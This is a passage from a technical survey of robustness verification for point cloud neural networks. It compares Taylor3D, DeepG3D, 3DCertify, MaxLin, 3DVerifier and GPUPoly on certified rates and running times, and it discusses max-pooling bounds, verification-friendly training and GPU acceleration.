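On a scan measured in metres, the error also grows in proportion to a point's distance from the axis. For a point 50 metres straight ahead, rotated by up to 1° either way, Taylor3D's lines are 7.6 mm apart for x and 0.3 mm apart for y. A box around the same motion must extend 87 cm in each direction along y.

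On 64-point clouds from ModelNet40, DeepG3D and Taylor3D each certified 95.7% of correctly classified objects against rotations of up to 60° about the vertical axis. Plain intervals certified 54.3%, and a refined interval method that divides the parameter range into 15,625 pieces certified 80.4%. For rotations of up to 10° about each of two axes, DeepG3D and Taylor3D each certified 73.9%, while plain intervals certified 3.3% and the refined method 4.3%.

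### Why the work is linear in the number of points

When a scan rotates, each point's new position depends only on its old position and the scan's rotation angle, so the verifier can bound each point separately. The work grows in proportion to the number of points and can be split across any number of processors.

Taylor3D's calculation also suits vectorised code, which applies one operation to a whole array. For a rotation, the sines, cosines and their ranges depend only on the angle, so the code computes them once. It can then apply a few multiplications and additions to the full columns of x and y values. A twist needs more work because it turns each point by an angle proportional to its height, so the sines and cosines differ from point to point.

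Taylor3D's output is small. Its two lines share a slope, so with one angle each coordinate needs only three numbers, the slope and two intercepts. For a scan of 100,000 points, that is 900,000 numbers, or about 7 megabytes at 8 bytes each.

DeepG3D also scales linearly with the number of points. But each coordinate needs its own linear programme and search, and the searches vary in length, which makes the method much harder to express as operations on whole arrays.

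Taylor3D requires the transformation to be twice continuously differentiable, meaning that its second derivatives exist and have no jumps. Point coordinates under rotation meet this condition, but pixel values in a rotated image generally don't, because interpolating between pixels produces a kink whenever the sampled position crosses from one group of pixels to the next. Range images and voxel grids can change even more abruptly, so Taylor3D's speed advantage applies to networks that take raw coordinates and doesn't directly extend to other lidar formats.

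### The cost of additional parameters

Lorenz and colleagues timed both methods on 64-point clouds. Besides rotation, they tested shearing, which slides points sideways in proportion to their height, and tapering, which widens or narrows the cloud with height. The table shows some of their results, with the largest parameter values in the first column.

| Transformation | Parameters | Taylor3D time | DeepG3D time | Certified, Taylor3D | Certified, DeepG3D |
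|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shear (0.02) | 2 | 0.07 ms | 230 ms | 93.5% | 93.5% |
| Taper (0.1) | 2 | 0.46 ms | 232 ms | 81.5% | 81.5% |
| Twist (10) | 1 | 0.70 ms | 209 ms | 76.1% | 76.1% |
| Rotation about three axes (1°) | 3 | 8.87 ms | 391 ms | 73.9% | 73.9% |
| Twist (20) and rotation (1°) | 2 | 3.21 ms | 515 ms | 7.6% | 16.3% |
| Taper (0.2) and rotation (1°) | 3 | 4.54 ms | 918 ms | 20.7% | 20.7% |
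| Twist (20), taper (0.2) and rotation (1°) | 4 | 65 ms | 65,447 ms | 5.4% | 5.4% |

Shearing is the easiest transformation to bound. It moves a point to (x + θ₁z, y + θ₂z, z), which is linear in the parameters, so the tangent is exact and the remainder is zero. Taylor3D can therefore get the linear bounds directly from the formula, while DeepG3D takes 230 milliseconds to search for them.

DeepG3D's time rises steeply with the number of parameters because its search has to cover every combination of their values. A full grid with N cells for each of k parameters has Nᵏ cells, so with 250 cells per parameter it has 15.6 million for three parameters and 3.9 billion for four. DeepG3D avoids most of these by splitting only the cells where the worst violation might lie. Even so, adding a twist to a taper and a rotation made it about 70 times slower in the larger of the two settings tested.

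Taylor3D became about 14 times slower in the same comparison. Lorenz and colleagues call its running time constant, in the sense that it evaluates a fixed formula for each coordinate without searching. But the formula gets longer as parameters are added. With four parameters it has 16 second derivatives, and combining transformations makes each derivative more complicated.

The two methods' certified rates are usually identical. The one large exception is a twist of up to 20 combined with a rotation of up to 1°, for which DeepG3D certified more than twice as many objects. It took about half a second longer per cloud, which would often be worthwhile. The paper's thousandfold speed-up comes from combining all three transformations, where neither method certified more than 5.4% of objects.

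### Scaling to 300,000 points

In an appendix, Lorenz and colleagues timed the two methods on far larger clouds, citing KITTI for realistic sizes. All runs used an AMD EPYC 7601 processor at 2.2 GHz. Taylor3D ran as vectorised NumPy code on one thread, while DeepG3D used DeepG's original parallel implementation with 16 threads. The table gives Taylor3D's times in milliseconds and DeepG3D's in seconds.

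| Points | Taylor3D, rotation | Taylor3D, twist | DeepG3D, rotation | DeepG3D, twist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 36 ms | 70 ms | 393 s | 366 s |
| 200,000 | 70 ms | 169 ms | 887 s | 848 s |
| 300,000 | 104 ms | 266 ms | 1,502 s | 1,496 s |

For rotation, Taylor3D's time increased by 34 milliseconds for each additional 100,000 points. At that rate, it would take about 43 milliseconds for a KITTI scan of 120,000 points. DeepG3D would need around eight minutes for the same scan.

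Lorenz and colleagues describe both methods as linear in the number of points. On logarithmic axes, where linear growth has a slope of 1, Taylor3D's slope between 100,000 and 300,000 points is 0.97 for rotation and 1.22 for twisting, while DeepG3D's slopes are 1.22 and 1.28. Three of the four curves are somewhat steeper than linear. The number of operations should still be close to linear, so the excess probably comes from the implementations or from differences between the clouds, but three measurements per curve are too few to tell.

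The 64-point timings would have predicted these results poorly. Taylor3D took about 11 microseconds per point to bound a twist on the small clouds, but only 0.7 microseconds per point at 100,000 points. On a small array, most of the time probably goes to calling the library functions, which takes the same time whatever the array's size. DeepG3D's time per point hardly changed, from 3.3 milliseconds on the small clouds to 3.7 at 100,000 points. Taylor3D was therefore 300 times faster than DeepG3D for twisting on the small clouds and 5,200 times faster at 100,000 points.

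### One vectorised thread against sixteen

Taylor3D's largest speed-up over DeepG3D in the test is 14,442 times, for rotating 300,000 points. DeepG3D used 16 threads and Taylor3D used one, so unequal hardware cannot explain Taylor3D's lead. The gap in total processor time could be up to 16 times larger.

The figure does not show how much of the lead comes from the mathematics, because the two programs also differ in how they use the processor, and DeepG3D's time depends on its number of samples and tolerance. A fairer test of the algorithms would include a vectorised DeepG3D. The appendix also has no multi-threaded run of Taylor3D, so it does not measure the effect of using more cores.

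Later work on images suggests that much of DeepG's slowness comes from its implementation. Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026), in *Certified geometric robustness*, rewrote DeepG for graphics processors under the name Super-DeepG. They showed that the best line through the samples must touch at least one of them, so with one parameter the code can try each sample in turn without a linear programming solver. They also replaced the step-by-step search with a uniform grid, which the processor can evaluate for all pixels in a single pass.

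On MNIST digits rotated by up to 30°, in steps of 1°, the original took 210.72 seconds per image and Super-DeepG took 0.40 seconds, which is 526 times faster. Both certified 98%. The speedup also reflects different hardware (a V100 graphics processor and a 20-core CPU), and the times include verifying the network, which the two programs do with different software.

If DeepG3D were sped up by the same factor, its time would fall from 1,502 seconds to about 2.9 seconds. Taylor3D on a single thread would still be about 27 times faster. This rough estimate suggests that Taylor3D has an algorithmic advantage for rotations, though one much smaller than a factor of 14,442.

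### Later work on transformations

Since 2021, research on point clouds has mostly changed other parts of the proof. *Towards General Robustness Verification of MaxPool-based Convolutional Neural Networks* (2024) builds on 3DCertify and improves its treatment of max pooling. *TPC* (2022) and *3DeformRS* (2022) cover rotation, shearing, twisting and tapering. Both use randomised smoothing, which runs the network on many randomly transformed clouds and gives a statistical guarantee, so they need no linear bounds on the coordinates.

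For images, the PWL method in *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (2024) uses more elaborate bounds, made of several linear pieces. Cohen and colleagues compared its published results with Super-DeepG's on MNIST digits rotated by up to 30°. With steps of 6°, PWL certified 91% of images at 28.3 seconds per image, and Super-DeepG certified 86% at 1.14 seconds. With steps of 1°, Super-DeepG certified 98% at 0.40 seconds, using fewer samples and a coarser grid. Narrowing the steps helped more than using more elaborate bounds, as expected if the error of a straight-line bound falls with the square of the range it covers.

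Narrow steps do not help plain intervals as much. Cohen and colleagues also tested FGV, a fast image verifier that relies on intervals, on a CIFAR-10 network without special training for it. With rotations of up to 10°, FGV levelled off at 23% certified, even with steps of 0.000002° and 443 seconds per image. Super-DeepG certified 65% in 1.9 seconds with steps of 1°. Part of this difference arises because FGV also uses intervals to bound the network itself.

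### The network is not included

The times for Taylor3D and DeepG3D cover only the bounds on the input. In the test with up to 300,000 points, Lorenz and colleagues did not verify a network. They suggest that Taylor3D could serve real-time applications, but a proof also requires verifying the network, which is much slower.

For a 64-point cloud and rotations of up to 3°, the network step took 56 to 119 seconds, depending on how the verifier grouped the inputs to the max pooling layer. DeepG3D bounds a single transformation of such a cloud in about 0.2 to 0.4 seconds, so replacing it with Taylor3D would shorten the whole proof by less than 1%. With four parameters, DeepG3D needed 32 to 65 seconds, about as long as the network step, so the saving becomes substantial.

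The imbalance is similar for images. On two large CIFAR-10 networks, Balunović and colleagues needed 25 seconds on average to compute DeepG's bounds, while the network verifier took 528 seconds per image on one and 1,652 seconds on the other.

Pérez and colleagues later ran all of 3DCertify on 64-point clouds, on a CPU because the software did not support graphics processors. They report about 13,000 seconds for rotations of up to 1° about the vertical axis and up to 89,000 seconds for 10°. These figures are probably totals for the 100 objects that Lorenz and colleagues drew at random from the test set. That would mean about 130 seconds per object for the smaller rotation, close to the times Lorenz and colleagues measured for the network step alone.

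## Proofs for point cloud networks, and the precision lost as points are added

A point cloud network has to combine its points at some stage, and a verifier loses much of its precision there. PointNet combines them by global max pooling. For a cloud of 2,048 points, the verifier must bound the maximum of 2,048 values for each of 1,024 features. Image networks usually pool over small patches, often 2 by 2 pixels, and the standard bounds for max pooling come from that setting. Lorenz and colleagues measured the average gap between DeepPoly's upper and lower bounds after each layer of PointNet and found that it widens sharply after the pooling layer.

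### Bounding a maximum

Let y be the largest of x₁, …, xₙ, where each xᵢ lies between a known lᵢ and a known uᵢ. DeepPoly uses the bounds

xⱼ ≤ y ≤ the largest uᵢ,

where xⱼ is the input with the highest lower bound. Any other input would also be a valid lower bound, because the maximum is at least as large as each of them. The upper bound is a constant. It no longer shows how y depends on the inputs, so nothing can cancel against it during backsubstitution.

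3DCertify first checks whether one input is always larger than the rest. For example, if x₁ lies between −1 and −0.1 and x₂ lies between 0 and 1, the output y is exactly x₂. If no input is always the largest, 3DCertify computes a convex hull, the smallest convex shape that contains every possible combination of inputs and output.

In the paper's example, x₁ lies between −1 and 0.25 and x₂ between 0 and 1, so either may be the larger. The possible combinations of x₁, x₂ and y form two flat pieces, one with y = x₁ and one with y = x₂. The hull around both has two sloping upper faces:

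- y ≤ 0.2 + 0.2x₁ + x₂
- y ≤ 0.25 + 0.75x₂

DeepPoly's procedure keeps only one upper bound per neuron, so 3DCertify keeps the second bound, because its right-hand side can reach only 1, while that of the first can reach 1.25. DeepPoly's own bound would be y ≤ 1.

The difference matters when a later layer subtracts something related to y, as in y − x₂. The true maximum of y − x₂ is 0.25, at x₁ = 0.25 and x₂ = 0. 3DCertify's bound gives 0.25 − 0.25x₂, which is also at most 0.25, so the bound on the maximum is exact. DeepPoly's bound gives 1 − x₂, which can be as large as 1.

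### Why the hull needs small groups

The time to compute the hull grows exponentially with the number of inputs, because every corner of the box of possible inputs is also a corner of the hull. With 10 inputs the box has 1,024 corners, and with 64 it has 1.8 × 10¹⁹.

3DCertify avoids this by taking the maximum in stages, over groups of up to 10 values. For 16 values, it bounds the maximum of the first eight and of the last eight, then the maximum of those two results. The number of hulls therefore grows only linearly with the number of points. With groups of eight, a 64-point cloud needs at most nine hulls per feature. A scan of 100,000 points would need about 14,300 per feature, or about 15 million for all 1,024 features.

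In theory, grouping loses precision because each hull covers only the values in its group. But at 64 points, Lorenz and colleagues certified 93.5% of objects whether they used groups of 4, 8 or 12, and the smallest groups took less than half as long as the largest. Groups larger than 12 would have taken more than three hours per cloud.

Keeping only one upper bound per maximum also loses precision. *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (2024) cites a proof that a verifier that relaxes each neuron separately cannot get exact bounds for any ReLU network computing the maximum of two inputs over a square. Relaxing several neurons jointly can give exact bounds for two or more inputs. *PRIMA* (2021) does this approximately for small groups of neurons and supports max pooling. But joint relaxations need exponentially many constraints in the worst case,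 and *Towards General Robustness Verification of MaxPool-based Convolutional Neural Networks* gives this as a reason to keep to one bound per neuron.

The method in that paper, MaxLin, dispenses with the hull. Let xᵢ be the input with the highest upper bound, uᵢ, and let uⱼ be the second-highest upper bound. Unless xᵢ is always the largest input, MaxLin uses

y ≤ uⱼ + (xᵢ − lᵢ)(uᵢ − uⱼ)/(uᵢ − lᵢ).

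For the example above, this gives 0.25 + 0.75x₂, the same bound that 3DCertify gets from the hull. MaxLin only has to find the two highest upper bounds, which takes time proportional to the number of points and needs no groups.

The formula also suggests why precision falls as clouds grow. The slope depends on the gap between the two highest upper bounds. If xᵢ ranges from 0 to 1, the slope is 0.75 when the second-highest upper bound is 0.25, but only 0.01 when it is 0.99, which makes the bound almost the same as DeepPoly's constant. When a cloud samples a surface more densely, each point has closer neighbours with nearly the same features, so near-ties for the maximum become more common.

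### Certified rates from 16 to 1,024 points

Lorenz and colleagues trained a separate PointNet for each cloud size. They then tried to prove, without splitting the range of angles, that no rotation of up to 3° about the vertical axis changes the predicted class. The percentages below are shares of the correctly classified objects in a random sample of 100.

| Points | CNN-Cert's bound | DeepPoly's bound | 3DCertify's bound |
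|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 3.7% | 95.1% | 97.5% |
| 32 | 3.6% | 94.0% | 94.0% |
| 64 | 3.3% | 91.3% | 93.5% |
| 128 | 2.2% | 72.2% | 81.1% |
| 256 | 4.4% | 51.1% | 66.7% |
| 512 | 5.6% | 39.3% | 49.4% |
| 1,024 | 6.7% | 28.1% | 37.1% |

CNN-Cert, an older verifier for image networks, bounds a maximum with a flat surface through n chosen points, which makes the bound very loose (Xiao, Bai and colleagues, 2022, *Certifying Robustness of Convolutional Neural Networks with Tight Linear Approximation*). CNN-Cert certifies almost nothing here at any size.

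3DCertify's bound helps most at 256 points, where it adds 15.6 percentage points to DeepPoly's rate. Even with this bound, the rate falls by 12 to 17 percentage points with each doubling beyond 128 points. Going from 1,024 points to a KITTI scan takes nearly seven more doublings.

Some of the failures may occur because the networks trained on larger clouds are less robust. But at 1,024 points, the tighter bound certifies 9 percentage points more than DeepPoly's on the same network, so at least that many of DeepPoly's failures come from its looser bound.

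Splitting the range of angles recovers some of the lost precision. With 64 points, 3DCertify certified 96.7% of objects for rotations of up to 20° in steps of 2°, a higher percentage than it certified for 3° without splitting. But each step requires another pass through the whole network.

The same verifier did much better on a segmentation network, which labels every point with the part of the object it belongs to, such as a wing or a chair leg. With 1,024 points and rotations of up to 5°, it certified the labels of 95.5% of the correctly labelled points. This is a percentage of points, so an object with 95% of its points certified may still have dozens of uncertified points. The network may depend less on the loosely bounded maxima because it pools only 128 features and passes each point's own features around the pooling layer.

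### Training a network to be verifiable

Lorenz and colleagues also certified 94.9% of objects with 2,048 points, twice as many points as in the last row of the table. This does not contradict the decline, because they trained this network differently, with interval bound propagation (IBP), and used a different input set, in which each coordinate of each point could change independently by up to 0.01.

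The objects are scaled to fit a sphere of radius 1. A rotation of 3° moves the outermost points by about 0.05, five times as far as the box allows. A rotation turns all the points by the same angle, whereas the box lets 6,144 values vary independently. The box contains every rotation of up to about 0.57° around any axis through the centre, so the certificate also covers those rotations, but it does not cover a rotation of 3°.

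At each step of IBP training, the program computes intervals for the class scores over the whole box and penalises the network if the worst scores in those intervals would give the wrong class. The network therefore learns weights that keep the intervals narrow, but fails to learn some features that would help it tell objects apart.

The next table compares this with ordinary training and with adversarial training, which uses inputs shifted in a direction that increases the network's error. In every case the box allows changes of up to 0.01.

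| Pooling | Training | Accuracy, 64 points | Accuracy, 256 points | Certified, 64 points | Certified, 256 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | Ordinary | 85.7% | 86.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Maximum | Adversarial | 84.4% | 85.6% | 22.2% | 3.2% |
| Maximum | IBP | 77.6% | 79.1% | 91.4% | 84.7% |
| Average | Ordinary | 81.9% | 84.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average | Adversarial | 80.1% | 80.7% | 47.7% | 43.7% |
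| Average | IBP | 72.7% | 72.6% | 85.3% | 76.7% |

With max pooling, IBP training lowers accuracy by 7 to 8 percentage points, to 77.4% for the 2,048-point network. The certified rate is calculated only over correctly classified objects, so roughly 73 of every 100 objects are both classified correctly and certified. An ordinary 256-point network classifies 86 of 100 correctly, but the verifier can certify none of them against this input set.

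The adversarially trained networks provide the clearest evidence that max pooling causes much of the loss. Between 64 and 256 points, the certified rate falls from 22.2% to 3.2% with max pooling, but only from 47.7% to 43.7% with average pooling. An average is linear, so DeepPoly represents it exactly for any number of points. *Advances in Set Function Learning* (2025) describes PointNet as almost the same design as the DeepSets network, with a maximum in place of a sum. A sum would be as easy to bound as an average. However, accuracy is 2 to 7 percentage points lower with average pooling. After IBP training, max pooling gives both a higher certified rate and higher accuracy.

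### 3DVerifier and the alignment network

Lorenz and colleagues left out PointNet's alignment networks, each of which computes a matrix from the whole cloud and multiplies every point by it. 3DVerifier, a tool by Mu, Ruan and colleagues (2022), can handle them. In their comparison of 13-layer networks, training accuracy was 81.3% with an alignment network and 74.1% without one.

The multiplication is hard to bound because both factors depend on the input. Let p be an entry of the matrix, between l₁ and u₁, and let q be a coordinate, between l₂ and u₂. 3DVerifier uses the linear bounds

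l₂p + l₁q − l₁l₂ ≤ pq ≤ u₂p + l₁q − l₁u₂.

The lower bound comes from multiplying out (p − l₁)(q − l₂) ≥ 0, and the upper bound from (p − l₁)(u₂ − q) ≥ 0. The error is never more than the product of the two ranges' widths. If p lies between 0.8 and 1.2 and q between 0.9 and 1.1, the error is at most 0.08. The coefficients have a closed form, so the verifier doesn't have to search for them.

Ordinary backsubstitution would have to follow two paths back from each product, one to the coordinates and one through the whole alignment network. 3DVerifier combines forward and backward propagation to avoid repeating this work:

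1. It uses backsubstitution to bound both factors by linear functions of the input.
2. It combines these into linear bounds on each product, again in terms of the input, and stores them.
3. For every later layer, it substitutes backwards only as far as the multiplication, then inserts the stored bounds.

Mu and colleagues compared the two tools on PointNets without alignment networks. Each point could move independently by up to ε, and the tools searched for the largest ε they could certify. The search had up to ten steps, and the table gives the time for one step on a 2.1 GHz Intel Xeon processor.

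| Points | Pooling | Layers | 3DVerifier | 3DCertify | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | Average | 5 | 0.51 s | 1.59 s | 3.1 |
| 64 | Average | 9 | 8.87 s | 92.08 s | 10.4 |
| 64 | Maximum | 5 | 0.40 s | 0.54 s | 1.4 |
| 64 | Maximum | 9 | 8.33 s | 51.43 s | 6.2 |
| 512 | Average | 5 | 15.27 s | 100.44 s | 6.6 |
| 512 | Maximum | 5 | 7.65 s | 18.52 s | 2.4 |
| 512 | Maximum | 9 | 58.31 s | 487.21 s | 8.4 |
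| 1,024 | Average | 5 | 50.05 s | 472.15 s | 9.4 |
| 1,024 | Maximum | 5 | 14.37 s | 21.01 s | 1.5 |

3DCertify stopped after verifying several objects in two of these settings (the 9-layer network at 512 points and the average-pooling network at 1,024 points), so the times for those settings come from a smaller test on ten objects. The largest ratio is about ten, although Mu and colleagues describe the gain on large networks as orders of magnitude.

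The paper's upper bound for max pooling also has a problem. When no input is always the largest, the printed formula is y ≤ xₖ, where xₖ is the input with the highest upper bound. In the earlier example this gives y ≤ x₂, which is false when x₁ = 0.25 and x₂ = 0, because y is then 0.25. If the released program uses this formula, its results for max pooling are not sound, and its larger certified values of ε may partly reflect the error. The rows with average pooling do not depend on the formula, and in them 3DVerifier is still 3 to 10 times faster and certifies values of ε about 30% to 65% larger.

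Verifying a 9-layer PointNet with an alignment network and max pooling took 4.3 seconds at 64 points, 56 seconds at 512 and 128 seconds at 1,024. Verifying a 13-layer version took 24 seconds at 64 points. These times grow somewhat faster than the number of points and are close to those for networks without alignment. The doubt about soundness is wider here, because the alignment network in the published 13-layer configuration has its own max pooling layer. That configuration is also smaller than the original PointNet, with one alignment network instead of two and 512 pooled features instead of 1,024.

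### MaxLin's running times

*Towards General Robustness Verification of MaxPool-based Convolutional Neural Networks* compares four bounds for max pooling inside the 3DCertify software. The PointNets were trained in the ordinary way, and each coordinate could change by up to 0.005. Ti-Lin, by Xiao and colleagues, minimises the volume between the upper and lower bounds of the pooling layer alone. MaxLin is designed to give the tightest upper bound on the pooling layer and the ReLU before it together.

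| Points | DeepPoly | 3DCertify | Ti-Lin | MaxLin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 72.7%, 10 s | 74.0%, 18 s | 74.0%, 12 s | 74.0%, 11 s |
| 32 | 54.9%, 18 s | 58.5%, 35 s | 58.5%, 21 s | 64.6%, 18 s |
| 64 | 32.6%, 36 s | 40.7%, 96 s | 36.0%, 43 s | 47.7%, 37 s |
| 128 | 4.5%, 81 s | 11.4%, 207 s | 2.3%, 110 s | 14.8%, 86 s |
| 256 | 1.1%, 178 s | 4.5%, 495 s | 1.1%, 248 s | 4.5%, 200 s |

MaxLin certifies at least as many objects as 3DCertify at every size and runs 1.7 to 2.6 times faster. It takes only slightly longer than DeepPoly, so replacing the hull with a formula removes nearly all the extra time needed for the tighter bound. When the number of points grows 16-fold, from 16 to 256, MaxLin's running time grows 19-fold, which is close to linear. If the growth stayed linear, a KITTI scan of 120,000 points would take about 26 hours.

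The proofs become too imprecise to certify most objects at much smaller sizes. At 256 points, neither method certifies more than 4.5% of objects, while 3DCertify certified 66.7% at that size for rotations of up to 3°. Those rotations can move the outermost points ten times as far as this box allows, but they are easier to verify because all the points turn by the same angle.

### PCV tests accuracy under attack

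Sarker, Ahmad and Dwyer (2023), in *PCV*, present a verifier for PointNet, but their algorithm does not prove anything about a set of inputs. It shifts each cloud in a direction that increases the network's error, adds random noise and measures the remaining accuracy. On a ten-class PointNet, accuracy fell to 43.1% with shifts of size 0.20. Testing 908 clouds of 1,024 points at seven shift sizes took about an hour and a quarter, or around 0.7 seconds per cloud and size. Comparing this with the proof times above would be misleading, because it is the time taken by tests.

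Sarker and colleagues also report that they could not use the existing verifiers Neurify and Marabou. They tried both through a common interface that supported only two-dimensional convolutions and so rejected PointNet. Lorenz and colleagues implement PointNet's per-point layers as one-dimensional convolutions, which apply the same small matrix to every point. So the obstacle was probably missing software support, not a mathematical limit.

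Support for max pooling has improved since 2021, when Lorenz and colleagues noted that the LiRPA software had no bounds for it. Ladner and colleagues list max pooling among the operations that LiRPA's current version handles on graphics processors, as part of α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 competition. But a verifier that supports a layer may still bound it loosely. On a small image network with max pooling, MaxLin certified up to 9.1% more than the version of α,β-CROWN available at the time, and ran up to 96.5 times faster.

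### Other lidar networks and full scans

No one appears to have published a robustness proof by bound propagation for a lidar network at full scan size. The 2,048-point proofs by Lorenz and colleagues are for single objects from computer-drawn models. In a real scan, an earlier step would have to cut out each object before the network could classify it, and the proofs do not cover that step.

Work since 2024 has not closed the gap. *Certified L2-Norm Robustness of 3D Point Cloud Recognition in the Frequency Domain* (2025) covers several network designs, but it certifies a majority vote over many sub-samples of the cloud and still deals with single objects. There seem to be no bound-propagation proofs for PointNet++, voxel- or pillar-based detectors, or point transformers.

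Each of these designs adds something new for a verifier to bound. PointNet++ computes features from groups of nearby points, and the members of a group can change when points move. Point transformers multiply features that all depend on the input. The inequality in 3DVerifier applies to such products, and Mu and colleagues adapted it from a verifier for transformers.

The pooling would be easier to verify in a pillar-based detector such as PointPillars, which runs a small PointNet on the points in each pillar. According to *SSCATeR* (2025), PointPillars keeps at most 100 points per pillar and drops the excess at random. 3DCertify's bounds still work fairly well for rotations when the maximum is taken over 100 values.

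The division into pillars is harder. On KITTI, the pillars are 16 cm wide, so if points are spread evenly and each can move by up to 1 cm along each horizontal axis, about 23% could cross into a neighbouring pillar. In a scan of 100,000 points, about 23,000 would each have at least two possible pillars, and a proof must cover every combination. The random selection of points in crowded pillars would also have to be fixed or included in the input set.

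The rest of the detector needs bounds too. *Deep Learning-based Cooperative LiDAR Sensing for Improved Vehicle Positioning* (2024) describes a further network that turns the pillar features into candidate boxes, and a final step that removes boxes that overlap too much. A small change in one box's score or position can change which of two overlapping boxes is kept. The property to prove is therefore more complicated than a comparison of class scores, because it must specify how far a kept box may move and whether a different box may replace it.

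## What vectorised, multi-core and GPU code gains

The same proof can take minutes or milliseconds, depending on how the code uses the hardware. In one test, rewriting a verifier and moving it from a CPU to a graphics processor (GPU) made it up to 68,000 times faster, though only part of that gain came from the GPU.

### Four levels of parallelism

Code can do several calculations at once in four ways, and most fast verifiers combine at least two.

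- **Array operations on one core.** A processor core has vector instructions that multiply several numbers in one step. Taylor3D needed nothing more to bound 300,000 rotating points in about a tenth of a second.
- **Several cores.** Each core can follow its own instructions, which suits irregular work such as separate linear programmes.
- **A GPU.** It has thousands of simple arithmetic units, which are fast when they all apply the same operation to different data. It also has its own limited memory, between 8 and 48 GB in most of the tests below.
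- **Several GPUs.** These add memory and arithmetic, but the link between two GPUs is much slower than each GPU's own memory.

Some parts of a proof are also easier to parallelise than others. Backsubstitution treats each neuron of a layer as a separate row of a matrix, so a GPU can work on all the rows together. For a PointNet and a scan of 100,000 points, the last layer before pooling has 102 million rows. The output layer offers little parallelism, because a classifier with ten classes has only ten rows there.

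Verifying several inputs together produces more answers per second but does not shorten the wait for any one answer. A spinning lidar on a car delivers one scan at a time, so collecting a batch of scans would take longer than using it.

The verifier must still bound the layers one at a time, and each backsubstitution goes through the layers in order. A plain network with 34 layers therefore needs nearly 600 sequential substitutions, however many arithmetic units are available.

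A search that splits the input set into boxes produces many independent subproblems. *GEAR* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies a neural network verifier's linear bounds to general optimisation problems and shows how to batch these subproblems. It stores all the coefficients for K boxes and m + 1 functions of n variables in one K × (m + 1) × n array, and the GPU updates thousands of boxes in each step. The bound on each box is looser than a linear programme would give, so the search needs more boxes, but the benefit of batching still outweighed this on problems with few or moderately many variables. GEAR solved 421 of 505 test problems within three minutes each, and Gurobi, the best of six conventional solvers, solved 401.

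### How GPUPoly packs the work

GPUPoly, the verifier by Müller and colleagues, computes DeepPoly's bounds on a GPU. Its basic operation is a matrix product, which GPUs compute efficiently, but in a convolutional network most entries of the matrices are zero. The older CPU version of DeepPoly stored only the non-zero coefficients, each with the index of its neuron. This saves memory, but vector instructions cannot process the resulting irregular list efficiently.

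GPUPoly uses the shape of the dependence sets instead. In a convolutional network, the earlier neurons that can influence a given neuron form a solid block. Suppose this block is W neurons wide at some layer, and that layer's filter is f wide and moves s positions at a time. One layer further back, the block is

(W − 1)·s + f

neurons wide. The calculation starts from W = 1, the neuron itself. Müller and colleagues give an example with a filter of width 3 followed, one layer back, by a filter of width 2, both moving one position at a time. The blocks are 3 and then 4 neurons wide. With two channels per layer, the first block has 18 of the layer's 50 neurons, and the second has 32 of 72.

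GPUPoly stores each block as a small dense array. To find where the block starts, it multiplies the neuron's position by the step sizes of all the layers in between. Blocks at a given layer are all the same size, so the GPU's threads can process them in step. GPUPoly divides the work by row and by channel of the earlier layer. In a residual network, where the signal splits into two paths and rejoins, it substitutes backwards along each path separately and adds the coefficients where the paths meet.

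The formula also applies to PointNet. Its layers before pooling are equivalent to convolutions with a filter one point wide, so the block is (1 − 1)·1 + 1 = 1 point wide at every depth, which keeps the cost linear in the number of points. But Müller and colleagues describe GPUPoly only for fully connected, convolutional and residual networks, so a PointNet proof would also need a GPU implementation of a bound for max pooling.

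A second saving, early termination, is to stop backsubstituting from a neuron once its sign is settled. The neuron's linear bounds are then exact, so a tighter range would not improve them. In the obstacle classifier, GPUPoly would backsubstitute only from the one unstable neuron.

In a large network the procedure is:

1. A quick interval pass gives every neuron a first range.
2. At each ReLU layer, one GPU thread per row checks whether the sign is settled.
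3. The threads count the unsettled rows together, which gives each of these rows a place in a smaller matrix, and copy them there.
4. GPUPoly backsubstitutes from the smaller matrix only. It recalculates the ranges along the way and drops further rows as their signs settle.
5. Another interval pass updates the ranges of the later layers.

If few signs settle early, the checks add almost nothing to the run time. If the matrix is still too large for the GPU's memory, GPUPoly processes it in chunks of rows, one at a time.

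### From seconds to milliseconds

Müller and colleagues compared GPUPoly on an Nvidia V100 GPU with DeepPoly on a 14-core CPU, using 500 images per network. The table gives median times per image. "Provable" training here means DiffAI, which penalises a network for loose bounds, as IBP training does.

| Network | Training | DeepPoly, 14 cores | GPUPoly, V100 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 6 dense layers of 500 | Ordinary | 8.3 s | 9.06 ms | 920 |
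| MNIST, 88,000 neurons | Ordinary | 271 s | 266 ms | 1,020 |
| CIFAR-10, 6 dense layers of 500 | Ordinary | 15 s | 8.04 ms | 1,870 |
| MNIST, 48,000 neurons | Provable | 12 s | 0.54 ms | 22,000 |
| CIFAR-10, 62,000 neurons | Provable | 38 s | 0.73 ms | 52,000 |
| CIFAR-10, 230,000 neurons | Provable | 309 s | 4.54 ms | 68,000 |

On each network, the two programs proved the same number of cases. The paper states a speedup of up to 250 times on ordinary networks, but the running times it reports imply speedups of 920 to 1,870 times.

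Even the smaller ratios probably reflect inefficient CPU code as well as faster hardware. For the first network in the table, full backsubstitution takes about 4.5 billion coefficient multiplications for the lower and upper bounds together. If all 14 cores were busy for 8.3 seconds, each finished one multiplication about every 67 clock cycles. A core of that type can do several per cycle. Sound rounding adds operations to each multiplication, but the CPU program was probably still far from the processor's limit, and better code would have narrowed the gap.

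The ratios above 20,000 are due in large part to early termination. It skips neurons whose sign is already settled, and provable training leaves few unsettled. A CPU program could skip the settled neurons too.

The effect of training is clearest for ResNet18, a residual network with 558,000 neurons. Müller and colleagues verified two versions with the same code on the same GPU. Verification took 397 seconds per image for the version with adversarial training and 16.9 milliseconds for the version with provable training, about 23,000 times less. The faster proofs also covered pixel changes 16 times as large.

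GPUPoly's best-known result is a median proof time of 34.5 milliseconds on a 34-layer residual network with 967,000 neurons. The network, which was trained for provable robustness, classified 356 of 1,000 test images correctly, and GPUPoly proved 229 of those robust. Networks trained this way have a long tail of slow cases, where early termination fails and a proof can take orders of magnitude longer.

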